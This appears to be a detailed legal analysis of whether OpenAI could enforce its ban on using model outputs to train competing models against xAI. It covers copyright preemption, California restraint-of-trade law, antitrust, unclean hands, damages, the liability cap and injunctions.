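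No court seems to have ruled on a ban of this kind, so both sides would have to argue from cases about telephone listings, song lyrics and social media posts. An arbitrator would hear the same arguments, but the decision would not bind later courts.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument

The most detailed case against such clauses is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford. They argue that AI companies' restrictions on models and outputs have much less legal force than most people assume, and that courts are least likely to enforce the bans on competition.

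Henderson and Lemley argue that OpenAI's clause differs from a software license because OpenAI doesn't own its outputs. A software company can attach conditions to a program because copying it without permission infringes the company's copyright, and a customer who breaks the conditions loses that permission. OpenAI has no similar permission to withdraw, so it has only the customer's promise. Henderson and Lemley think a company should not be able to use such promises to recreate the control that copyright law doesn't give it. They compare this to a dictionary publisher trying to dictate how readers use the words they look up.

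One could reply that OpenAI's customers, unlike the dictionary's readers, agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts usually treat online terms as contracts. They also accept that some AI terms may be enforceable against a user who really entered into an agreement, particularly in parts of the country where courts rarely let copyright law override contracts.

They are more sympathetic to terms that prohibit harmful uses, such as impersonating real people. A court could see such a ban as protecting privacy or public safety, while a ban on competing models mainly protects the company's business. They also consider bans on competing models hypocritical, given how AI companies train their own models.

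In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued to enforce such terms. They suggest that OpenAI and its competitors have a reason not to sue even if they expect to win. These companies train on text from other people's websites, many of which forbid it, so they benefit when copyright law overrides a website's terms. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its ban against xAI, a website that OpenAI had scraped could cite the decision against OpenAI. Google may have a similar reason for not suing the companies that scrape YouTube.

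A search found no published article that directly answers Henderson and Lemley. The best answers are court decisions that enforce contracts over material the plaintiff does not own. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) takes a view of copyright law similar to Henderson and Lemley's. It describes the exclusion of systems and methods from copyright protection as a deliberate choice that preserves competition.

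### Express preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, including some claims for breach of contract. In section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, Congress expressly displaced state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts apply this rule in two steps:

1. They ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright law covers, such as writing, images or software.
2. They ask whether the plaintiff is claiming a right equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt, distribute or display a work.

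If both answers are yes, the claim fails. A claim can avoid this if it requires proof of an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Suppose a website sues a rival for unfair competition. If its whole case is that the rival copied its recipes, calling the copying unfair competition doesn't help. If the rival had promised to pay a dollar for each recipe and didn't, the promise to pay would usually be an extra element, even in courts that are strict about preemption.

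The first step is uncertain for AI outputs. Material can be of a kind that copyright law covers even if copyright doesn't protect it. A list of telephone numbers, for example, is a piece of writing, though usually too unoriginal for copyright. Courts treat such material as covered because otherwise states could grant the rights that Congress chose to withhold. But Henderson and Lemley knew of no case that decided whether this also applies to text written by a machine.

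OpenAI could argue that copyright law covers only works of authorship, and that a text without an author is not one. xAI could reply that courts treat written collections of facts as covered, even though facts have no author either. xAI's argument seems better, because ChatGPT's output is also written text, and the reason for stopping states from protecting what Congress left free applies equally to it.

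Courts disagree more sharply about the second step. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced a contract over data that copyright did not protect. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on discs, with a licence that limited ordinary buyers to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The court held that a "simple two-party contract" does not create a right equivalent to copyright, because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

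ProCD charged businesses more than private buyers, and its licence barred businesses from using the cheaper version. OpenAI could defend its clause similarly, by arguing that it can sell answers cheaply to a school or a software company partly because those customers have agreed not to use the answers to build a competing model.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a stricter view in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of obtaining the transcriptions through another company and displaying them in search results, contrary to Genius's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted its contract claim because Genius was really trying to control who could copy and adapt the text.

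Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's dispute with Google "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. They are right about ownership, since OpenAI doesn't own its outputs and Genius didn't own the lyrics. But Genius objected to Google copying and displaying its transcriptions. OpenAI lets customers copy, publish and sell their outputs but forbids them to use the outputs to develop a competing model. Copyright law doesn't give owners a separate right to prevent competition, so OpenAI can argue that its clause is not equivalent to copyright.

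xAI could reply that a developer has to copy the answers into a training set, and that the clause therefore controls both copying and what people make from the copies. OpenAI's distinction still seems sound, but it would help xAI elsewhere. The more OpenAI insists that it is restricting competition rather than copying, the more the clause looks like a restraint of trade.

Because xAI and OpenAI are both in California, the Ninth Circuit's decisions would probably matter most. Those decisions tend to follow ProCD, according to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* by Guy Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University who has studied how courts treat contracts over copyrighted goods.

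Henderson and Lemley are less sure, saying only that the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" belongs with the stricter courts. One reason for doubt is *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim about how Google displayed other companies' websites on Android phones. But those companies had no agreement with Google and relied instead on an "implied-in-law contract", which courts use to make someone pay for a benefit they kept unfairly, even without a promise to pay. The case would not help xAI much if someone with authority had accepted OpenAI's terms on its behalf. Express preemption is therefore unlikely to protect xAI in the Ninth Circuit.

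### Conflict preemption and Musk's defeat over scraping

Federal law can also displace a contract that would obstruct Congress's aims, even if the contract creates nothing equivalent to copyright. Lawyers call this conflict preemption. Musk's company X Corp. lost on this ground in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, which Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided on 9 May 2024.

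Bright Data collects public information from websites and sells it. X Corp. sued it for scraping public posts from X, which X's terms forbid. Bright Data argued that it had closed its account and no longer had a contract with X. Judge Alsup rejected this argument because Bright Data knew the terms and kept using the site. But he dismissed the claims about copying and selling posts, since enforcing the terms would let X run "its own private copyright system". He found that enforcing them would conflict with copyright law in three ways.

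X's users owned the copyright in their posts. They had given X permission to share the posts, but not the right to stop others from using them. X was claiming that right anyway. For example, a photographer might be happy for others to copy a picture she had posted, but X's terms forbade them to scrape it.

This is the weakest comparison with OpenAI's clause. Any copyright in an output normally belongs to the customer, who has agreed to the restriction.

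X's terms banned scraping even where copyright law would permit it as fair use. OpenAI's clause likewise makes no exception for fair use. If an output contains a few lines from a novel, copyright law might allow a developer to train on them, but the clause forbids this if the developer's model competes with OpenAI.

X was trying to control material that Congress left outside copyright, such as user names, likes and very short comments. This conflict with copyright law gives xAI its best argument, because most of ChatGPT's answers may also have no copyright protection.

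Henderson and Lemley conclude that a ban on competing models "checks off every box" in Alsup's decision. This overlooks some important differences.

Alsup repeatedly stressed that Bright Data had taken information that was already public. OpenAI's model writes each answer for a particular customer, so the clause doesn't withdraw anything from the public. But this difference is smaller than it appears, because anyone can use ChatGPT, often for free, and OpenAI imposes the same ban on all its customers, much as X imposed its terms on all its users.

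Alsup also distinguished X's terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". OpenAI could argue that xAI is a sophisticated company that knew what it was agreeing to, but this would probably not be enough, because Alsup called Bright Data sophisticated too and still ruled in its favour. He was concerned that X had imposed standard terms on hundreds of millions of people. Rub thinks the case for preemption would have been much weaker if X and Bright Data had negotiated their agreement. OpenAI would be in a better position if xAI had a negotiated order form that repeated the ban than if an xAI engineer had only clicked to accept the standard terms.

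A court would also consider why OpenAI wants the restriction. Alsup thought copyright law should not stop a social media company from protecting its users' privacy, which is not a purpose of copyright. But X wanted to be paid for the data, which it also sold through its API. OpenAI wants to protect its investment in its models, which sounds much like the reason copyright exists.

OpenAI could add that distilled models may lack its safeguards. But the clause does not fit that purpose well, because it restricts what customers build based on whether the model competes with OpenAI, regardless of whether it is safe.

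Alsup was a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow his decision. *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), a note on the decision by the law firm Skadden, describes his approach as "different, and broader" than the usual test. Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the issue.

He had relied on the Ninth Circuit's warning, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that giving platforms unrestricted control over public data could create "information monopolies". Rub points out that LinkedIn later won that dispute by enforcing its user agreement.

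The Ninth Circuit will probably never get to rule in X's case. Alsup later let X revive its claims that scraping had strained its servers, but not its claims about the data, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*. In June 2025, X and Bright Data told him they had agreed in principle to settle, MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025) reports.

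xAI could now use the reasoning that defeated X, even though the two companies merged in 2025. Courts sometimes stop a party from reversing its position after persuading an earlier court to accept it. That rule probably wouldn't apply here because Alsup rejected X's position. OpenAI could still quote X's arguments to make xAI look inconsistent. In March 2025, X told Alsup that it did not have to let rivals "free ride" on its platform, according to Eslinger (2025), in *X Says It Doesn't Owe Rivals 'Free Ride' In Data Scraping Row*. OpenAI would make much the same argument about Grok.

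### Reddit v. Anthropic

A more recent decision about AI training favours OpenAI. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit's discussions to train Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that Reddit had relabelled a "quintessential" copyright claim because it does not own its users' posts.

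On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson rejected this argument and sent the case back. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026), she agreed that Reddit's content was the kind copyright law covers, but found an extra element in every claim. Reddit's user agreement restricted scraping for commercial use, which she considered different in kind from anything in the Copyright Act.

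OpenAI could argue that its clause also restricts a commercial purpose. Thompson referred to "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access" in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she relied on the Reddit agreement's limits on methods of access and its ban on conduct that could damage Reddit's systems. Reddit also claimed to be protecting its users' privacy. OpenAI's competing-models clause, taken alone, doesn't cover methods of access, damage to systems or user privacy.

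Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case, and a federal court's order sending a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction generally can't be appealed. Anthropic could therefore raise preemption again in state court, and did. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing in August 2026, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. A search found no decision since. If Anthropic wins on preemption, xAI will have a California ruling that copyright law overrides a contract claim about AI training. The ruling would also threaten Anthropic's own ban on competing models.

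In an earlier dispute with a similar outcome, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for breaking an open-source software licence that required it to release source code. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) explains that Vizio also moved the case to federal court on copyright grounds and lost. But the Conservancy was asking Vizio to release code, which copyright law alone would rarely require. OpenAI would be asking xAI not to use text, which is closer to what a copyright owner asks for.

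Courts are less consistent about claims that don't rest on an agreement. Thompson let Reddit's unjust enrichment claim survive partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed the site's technical safeguards. In Reddit's case against the data company SerpApi, another court dismissed similar claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court did not consider bypassing safeguards a sufficient extra element.

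The Ninth Circuit ruled on a related issue on 4 August 2026, in a case about Perplexity, whose AI assistant shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon had sued under computer-hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen reports that the court noted its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. This suggests that the judges saw nothing generally improper about such terms, but they did not decide whether copyright law overrides them.

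These cases suggest that OpenAI should rely on its rules about access as well as the competing-models clause, if the facts allow it. Suppose xAI ran scripts on a hundred ChatGPT accounts to get around the usage limits. OpenAI could sue over the scripts and the evasion, which have little to do with copyright. Under Alsup's decision, it would also have to show that this kind of access caused harm, such as extra server costs. If xAI used the API normally, OpenAI would have to answer the preemption argument.

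### Is the clause a restraint of trade?

Section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts apply this strictly to employment. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the California Supreme Court held that employers generally cannot stop former employees from competing with them, even if the restriction is reasonable.

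xAI would like the same strict rule to apply to OpenAI's clause, but the court adopted a more flexible one for agreements between businesses in Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen (2020). Ixchel had been working with another company, Forward Pharma, on a drug for a neurological disease. Biogen then settled a patent dispute with Forward, which agreed to stop developing drugs of that type and ended its work with Ixchel. Ixchel argued that section 16600 made the settlement's restriction void.

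The court held that a restraint on business dealings is void only if it is unreasonable. Under this test, called the rule of reason, judges compare the restraint's harm to competition with its benefits. The court explained that businesses often accept such limits for legitimate reasons, for example when a shop agrees to buy from only one supplier in exchange for a reliable supply. It did not decide whether Biogen's agreement passed the test.

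OpenAI might first argue that its clause does not restrain xAI from engaging in business at all, because xAI can still build as many chatbots as it likes. This argument is unlikely to settle the question, since a contract can restrain a business without shutting it down, but it is a good reason to think the restraint is modest.

xAI would have to show that the clause harms competition in the market, not just that Grok would be better or cheaper if xAI could use OpenAI's outputs. This would be difficult because Grok competes with ChatGPT, and xAI can train it on human writing, on the outputs of its own models or on those of models whose licences allow distillation, such as DeepSeek's R1. Musk's ranking of the leading AI providers would also weaken xAI's argument, because he did not put OpenAI first. A company that faces this much competition has less power to harm the market by withholding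 its outputs.

xAI's case would be stronger if it could show that the whole industry imposes similar bans. Henderson and Lemley list restrictions on competing models or products in the 2024 terms of Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and Microsoft, among others. If every leading developer forbids distillation, a newcomer can't avoid OpenAI's ban by paying a different company. It would have to learn from weaker models or spend far more on human experts.

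But developers are allowed to train on the outputs of some good models. Meta banned developers from using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, then lifted that restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. xAI would need evidence that models with permissive licences are too weak to replace the restricted ones, and that this has kept real competitors out of the market. A small startup could provide that evidence more easily than xAI, which has already built a leading chatbot.

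OpenAI would say that the clause stops rivals from free-riding on its research. Suppose a rival buys a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model that costs $10 per million tokens. The rival would pay $10,000 to learn from a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. If OpenAI couldn't forbid this, it might raise its prices, hide more of its models' reasoning or limit access to its best models, which would leave ordinary customers worse off.

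xAI could reply that OpenAI sets its own prices and has other ways to protect itself, such as limiting how many answers an account can request. It could also argue that distillation makes good models cheaper for the public. These are reasonable points, but usage limits are easy to evade with extra accounts, and higher prices would fall on customers who have no interest in building a rival.

OpenAI would probably pass this test if xAI had trained Grok on many answers from OpenAI's models. A court might be less willing to enforce the clause against an xAI engineer who asked ChatGPT to fix a script, since such help copies little of OpenAI's work. The words "to that extent" in section 16600 would let a judge refuse to enforce the ban on minor assistance but keep the ban on training.

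### Antitrust

Federal antitrust law would raise many of the same questions. Companies can usually choose their customers, so OpenAI would face little antitrust risk if it refused to serve xAI. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts are more suspicious when a company offers access on the condition that the customer does not compete. In 2024, for example, a federal court in California let users sue LinkedIn over an alleged policy of giving better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

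Bright Data also used this approach against X, bringing its own antitrust claims alleging that X had changed its terms to monopolise public data and help xAI and Grok. Alsup refused to dismiss most of these claims in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025) reports that X asked for an immediate appeal and warned that many other websites with similar scraping bans could face such claims. The companies settled soon afterwards.

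X's terms interfered more with other companies' business than OpenAI's clause does. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), X's terms barred its users from ever buying from a business that scraped X, so a data seller could have lost customers who had no part in the scraping. OpenAI's clause doesn't stop anyone from buying Grok, even if xAI has distilled OpenAI's models.

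To win, xAI would generally also have to define the relevant market and show that OpenAI has power over it. This would be expensive and might fail because OpenAI has strong competitors, the same reason xAI's argument under section 16600 might fail. xAI has less reason to try this if the state-law test might give it the same result.

### Misuse

Copyright misuse is a defence to copyright infringement. It applies when the owner uses a copyright to control something outside it. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program for designing cutting tools because the owner's standard licence banned customers from writing competing software for 99 years. In a later case, Alcatel v. DGI, a company licensed its telephone switch software only for use with its own equipment. The court found misuse because this gave the company control over equipment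 that its copyright did not cover.

These cases resemble a developer using its rights in one model to restrict the next, but they don't fit a breach of contract claim well. The copyright misuse defence limits what an owner can do with a copyright, and OpenAI would not be relying on one. A court would have to extend the defence to contracts, though xAI could make the same complaint under section 16600 without asking for a new rule. OpenAI's clause is also narrower than Lasercomb's, which banned customers from writing competing software even if they used nothing of Lasercomb's. OpenAI's customers may build a competing model as long as they don't use its outputs.

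### Unclean hands

xAI could turn OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence from the Musk trial against it, citing OpenAI's own conduct. The defence matters most when the plaintiff wants an injunction, but California courts also allow it against claims for damages.

xAI would argue that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on other people's writing without permission and therefore should not be able to object when someone trains on ChatGPT. The difficulty is that the misconduct has to relate directly to the dispute. Even if OpenAI wronged thousands of novelists, this would not affect its agreement with xAI or the harm it suffered when xAI broke that agreement. OpenAI would also deny having done anything wrong.

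Musk's complaint in 2023 that OpenAI had scraped X for training data would give xAI a closer connection, because X and xAI now belong to the same group. But the scraping would still be separate from xAI's use of ChatGPT, and it would involve X's terms, not xAI's. OpenAI could also rely on Alsup's decision that copyright law prevented X from enforcing its ban on copying public posts.

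## What could OpenAI win?

If OpenAI proved that xAI had broken an enforceable clause, it could close xAI's accounts without going to court and could probably get an order against further distillation. Recovering a large sum would be harder, because the business terms normally cap xAI's liability at what it paid OpenAI in a year. OpenAI would have the least chance of making xAI delete a version of Grok.

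### Closing the accounts

The Services Agreement says OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates it. OpenAI should try to warn the customer first, but it can act without warning when reasonably necessary. It should also help restore access once it verifies that the customer has fixed the problem.

Ending the contract takes longer because OpenAI has to give written notice of a material breach and can terminate only if the customer fails to cure it within 30 days. xAI could quickly stop collecting answers, but it couldn't easily remove what Grok had already learned from them. It's unclear from the agreement whether stopping would be enough to cure the breach.

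Termination could also bring OpenAI some money, because any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once. If xAI had committed to spend $5 million and had paid $3 million, it would owe the other $2 million.

Under the consumer terms, OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke the terms. The user can appeal to OpenAI's support team.

Closing accounts would only stop xAI from collecting new Output. Neither set of terms requires a customer to delete saved Output, so xAI would keep the answers it already had. Its staff could also keep collecting through personal accounts or an intermediary, as they allegedly did after Anthropic cut off their access to Claude.

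### Arbitrator or judge?

Claims for money go to arbitration under both sets of terms. The two sides first have 60 days to settle, during which either can insist on a settlement conference. After that, either can start a case before a single arbitrator at National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company. Individual users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but the Services Agreement has no opt-out for businesses.

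An arbitrator's decision is usually final. Courts can overturn it for reasons such as corruption, but rarely because the arbitrator misunderstood the law. If the arbitrator misread the liability cap, for instance, the decision would probably stand.

Both sets of terms include an exception that lets OpenAI ask a judge for injunctions and other equitable relief "to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". Under the consumer terms, it can do so without waiting 60 days. The exception in the Services Agreement mentions only arbitration, so xAI could argue that OpenAI still had to try to settle first. Waiting would do OpenAI little harm if it had already suspended the account.

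If xAI were running accounts that send mathematics problems to ChatGPT, a judge could order it to stop, because it would be using OpenAI's services. If xAI had already closed the accounts and was training Grok on the saved answers, it could argue that only an arbitrator can deal with the matter, because the terms treat Output as something different from the services.

OpenAI could reply that xAI abused the services by collecting answers for a forbidden purpose, and that training on those answers continues the abuse. But xAI's reading seems closer to the wording, since by June there is no use of the services left to stop. The two sides might also disagree about who should settle this point. The Services Agreement leaves "all issues" to the arbitrator, with a few exceptions that don't cover this one.

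Both sets of terms waive the right to a jury if a dispute reaches court, but that waiver probably wouldn't hold in California. According to the law firm Littler, the state's Supreme Court decided in Grafton Partners v. Superior Court (2005) that people can't give up a jury trial by contract before a dispute arises.

Federal courts have to follow the same rule when they hear a California contract claim between citizens of different states. In *County of Orange v. U.S. Dist. Court for Cent. Dist. of Cal* (2015), as summarised by Justia, Orange County sued a technology contractor and asked for a jury. The trial judge refused because the county had signed a waiver, but the Ninth Circuit held that the waiver was unenforceable.

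*Ninth Circuit*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that companies wishing to avoid California juries consider arbitration, which OpenAI's terms require. A jury would therefore matter only if a claim for damages ended up in court, for example because neither side asked for arbitration. Judges decide requests for injunctions without a jury.

### What is the breach worth?

**Lost profits.** Damages for breach of contract should put the plaintiff where it would have been without the breach. The law firm Bona Law explains that, under section 3300 of the California Civil Code, they cover harm the breach caused or would ordinarily be likely to cause. Without OpenAI's outputs, Grok might have been weaker or come out later, and some of its customers might have stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI could claim the profits it would have made from those customers.

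OpenAI would have trouble showing how many customers it lost because of distillation. Suppose 500 companies moved from OpenAI to xAI, and OpenAI lost $40,000 in profit on each, for a total of $20 million. If a survey finds that one in ten moved because Grok was good at programming, and an expert estimates that a quarter of those would have stayed if xAI hadn't distilled OpenAI's models, OpenAI's claim falls to $500,000.

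xAI would dispute both estimates. The second is especially difficult, because the most direct test would be to train another Grok without OpenAI's answers and compare the two. Smaller training runs would cost less but give only a rough idea.

The California Supreme Court has been cautious about claims for lost future profits. In Lewis Jorge v. Pomona Unified School District (2004), a builder lost a school contract and claimed the profits it would have made on later projects. The court refused to award them, partly because the school district could not have foreseen that loss when it signed the contract. OpenAI has a better argument on foreseeability, because a company that promises not to build a competing model with OpenAI's outputs can foresee that breaking the promise may take customers from OpenAI.

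OpenAI would not have to prove the exact amount of its loss if it could prove that it had lost something. In one case, a company called Urica accused a competitor, Medline, of interfering with its supply contract. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law in a decision published by FindLaw, explained that a plaintiff must show that it suffered damage before it can use the defendant's profits to measure the amount. Urica failed because its supplier had other reasons for refusing to quote prices for new customers. xAI could similarly argue that customers chose Grok for its price.

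OpenAI could instead claim the **licence fee** xAI would have paid to train on OpenAI's outputs. The Northern District of California's *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* (2017) supports this approach. Artifex let companies use Ghostscript, its software for reading PDF files, if they either paid for a commercial licence or published the source code of the products they built with it. Hancom used Ghostscript in its office software for eight years and did neither.

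Hancom argued that Artifex had lost nothing because the licence was free. It relied on section 3358 of the Civil Code, which prevents a plaintiff from recovering more than it would have gained if both sides had kept the contract. The court disagreed and held that a jury could use the price of the commercial licence to value Hancom's broken promise, even though Hancom had never agreed to pay that price.

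OpenAI's standard terms don't offer permission to train a rival chatbot, so there is no obvious price for it. The Artifex court distinguished a New York case in which the plaintiff had no comparable licence. But it also cited Grail Semiconductor v. Mitsubishi (2014), in which a California appeals court accepted an estimate of what Mitsubishi would have paid to use another company's confidential technology. Experts could make a similar estimate here, although OpenAI might argue for hundreds of millions of dollars and xAI for very little.

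OpenAI probably couldn't claim the cost of building the model that xAI distilled, because OpenAI still has the model. In Oracle v. SAP (2010), another judge in the same district refused to award the full replacement value of software that Oracle still had and could still sell.

OpenAI might ask for the money xAI saved by using its outputs. Suppose xAI needed two million worked programming solutions, and human experts would have charged $50 each, or $100 million in total. If xAI got them from OpenAI's API for $2 million, OpenAI might claim the $98 million difference. OpenAI then wouldn't have to trace lost customers, but contract law normally compensates the plaintiff's loss rather than taking away the defendant's gain.

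The Ninth Circuit's *Foster Poultry Farms, Inc. v. SunTrust Bank* (2010) is a useful exception for OpenAI because the court held that a defendant's unfair gain can satisfy the "damages" element of a contract claim. SunTrust had promised to keep Foster's financial information confidential, then used it when deciding whether to lend to trusts linked to one of Foster's competitors. Foster couldn't prove any financial loss, but the court still made the bank hand over the interest and fees it had earned. On that reasoning, OpenAI might win even if it couldn't show that it had lost any customers.

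The decision is of limited help to OpenAI because it is not binding precedent and it concerned confidential information that belonged to the plaintiff. By contrast, OpenAI's customers own their Output, and the Services Agreement treats it as confidential to protect them. The Artifex court applied the same reasoning to a software licence, but only in refusing to rule out the remedy before trial.

OpenAI could also cite section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment. A Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, and courts may follow it but don't have to. Open Casebook's *Restatement (3d) Restitution 36, 38 and 39* reproduces the rule. A plaintiff can recover the defendant's profit instead of its own damages if:

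1. the defendant broke the contract deliberately;
2. it profited from the breach;
3. ordinary damages would not adequately protect what the plaintiff was promised.

The third condition is normally met when the plaintiff couldn't use the damages to buy an equivalent elsewhere. This favours OpenAI, because no other company can sell it a promise that xAI won't distil OpenAI's models. Profit under the rule also includes money that the defendant saved, so the $98 million could qualify. OpenAI would still have to show that xAI knew it was breaking the contract.

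It is uncertain how readily a California court would apply section 39. When the American Law Institute (2005) discussed a draft, the speaker presenting it called the section "something of an innovation" and perhaps the part most open to criticism. The section's outcomes came from real cases, but nobody had stated them as a general rule before.

Even under section 39, xAI could dispute how much it saved. If it could have used DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows distillation, to produce similar solutions for $3 million, it saved only $1 million by using OpenAI's models. That argument works only for training after R1 came out in January 2025, and only if R1's solutions were good enough.

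OpenAI couldn't recover punitive damages for a breach of contract alone, even a malicious one. It would probably have to pay its own lawyers. In its consumer terms, it promises not to seek legal fees in arbitration unless the arbitrator finds the user's claim frivolous.

### How the liability cap works

The Services Agreement bars claims for indirect losses, including lost profits, and caps the total that either side can owe the other. The competing-models clause is exempt from the bar on indirect losses but not from the cap.

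The cap is the amount the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". It doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's bills. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exceptions in the version that took effect on 1 January 2026. The indemnities cover claims by outsiders, such as an author who sues OpenAI over something a customer did, so they wouldn't help OpenAI recover its own losses.

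In the following hypothetical cases, OpenAI proves that distillation cost it $100 million:

| How xAI got the answers | Paid in the previous twelve months | Most OpenAI could recover |
|---|---|---|
| API account, ordinary breach | $2 million | $2 million |
| API account, wilful misconduct | $2 million | $100 million |
| 100 ChatGPT accounts at $20 a month, opened on xAI's behalf | $24,000 | $100 million |

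In the first case, OpenAI would recover 2% of its loss. The cap would be lower if xAI had spent less on the API. A rival that spent $10,000 would owe at most $10,000, even if the answers had greatly improved its chatbot.

The date of the "event" could matter as much as the amount. Suppose xAI spent $2 million on the API in 2024 and nothing after that, then trained a new model on the saved answers in February 2026. If the event was the training, the cap would be zero, because xAI had paid nothing in the previous twelve months. OpenAI would argue that the event was the collection of the answers in 2024.

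The third case has a different result because the consumer terms limit only OpenAI's liability, not the user's. xAI could therefore owe far more for using cheap ChatGPT subscriptions than for using an expensive API account. But OpenAI would have to show that the terms of those accounts bound xAI, since an engineer who had acted alone could not pay $100 million.

OpenAI presumably didn't intend this result. It seems to have wanted protection against customers' claims and, in the business terms, gave customers the same protection in return. If xAI had negotiated an order form with a different cap, that cap would take precedence.

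OpenAI would argue that knowingly training on forbidden outputs is wilful misconduct, which is an exception to the liability cap. The cap covers liability "under the Agreement", so OpenAI could argue that the exception would have little effect unless it included at least some deliberate breaches of contract.

xAI has a strong reply. OpenAI exempted breaches of the restrictions from the bar on indirect losses but not from the cap, which appears in the very next paragraph. If it had wanted unlimited damages for distillation, it could have repeated the exemption there. OpenAI also wrote the contract, so a court that found the wording unclear might prefer xAI's reading.

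In California, wilful misconduct usually means more than a deliberate breach. In *CIP Jardinette Holding, LLC v. RCMF 2018-FL2 Marathon Street, LLC* (2025), the California Court of Appeal considered a dispute over an $8.8 million renovation loan. The lender could be held liable only for fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It declared the loan in default, and the borrower's side claimed that the lender had misread the contract. The court held that even if the lender had done so, this was not wilful misconduct, which requires knowledge that serious harm will probably follow or reckless disregard of that risk.

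OpenAI could distinguish that case, because knowingly breaking a promise is different from misreading it. The decision is also unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it in California courts. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger if xAI had used false names or hidden its accounts than if it had openly used its own account, believing that everyone did the same.

**Wilful injury.** California law can also override a liability cap. Section 1668 of the Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for fraud or for "willful injury to the person or property of another". Justice Liu (2025) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* that the section applies to caps as well as complete exemptions.

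The facts are a little like distillation. New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the supermarket chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract forbade VanLaw to reverse-engineer the sauce and limited the damages either side could claim. New England alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then dropped New England. New England sued for $6 million in lost profits, plus punitive damages.

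The court held that the limits could not protect VanLaw from liability for wilful injury, even though two businesses had agreed to them. But it added that companies may limit their liability for "pure breaches of contract", including deliberate ones. To escape the limits, New England would have to show that VanLaw had broken a legal duty separate from the contract. The court did not decide whether VanLaw had done so.

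Under this decision, the cap would therefore still apply if OpenAI proved only that xAI knowingly broke the competing-models clause. OpenAI would also need a claim based on a separate duty, such as fraud. It couldn't just restate the breach as such a claim, because courts generally require proof of harm beyond the breach itself.

### Can OpenAI make xAI stop, or delete Grok?

The cap limits what xAI would have to pay, not what a judge or arbitrator could order it to do. An injunction could therefore be worth more to OpenAI than damages.

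**An order to stop future use** would be the easiest to justify, because it would only make xAI keep its promise. Section 3422 of the California Civil Code lets a court grant a permanent injunction when money would not be an adequate remedy or the right amount would be extremely difficult to work out. The difficulty of tracing lost customers would help OpenAI meet that test.

xAI could answer that OpenAI chose to accept limited damages. It could also compare the competing-models clause with the rules on confidential information. In the Services Agreement, customers acknowledge that damages alone would not be enough if they leaked OpenAI's secrets. They make no such acknowledgement about competing models. This is a fair point, but it wouldn't prevent a judge from reaching the same conclusion on the evidence.

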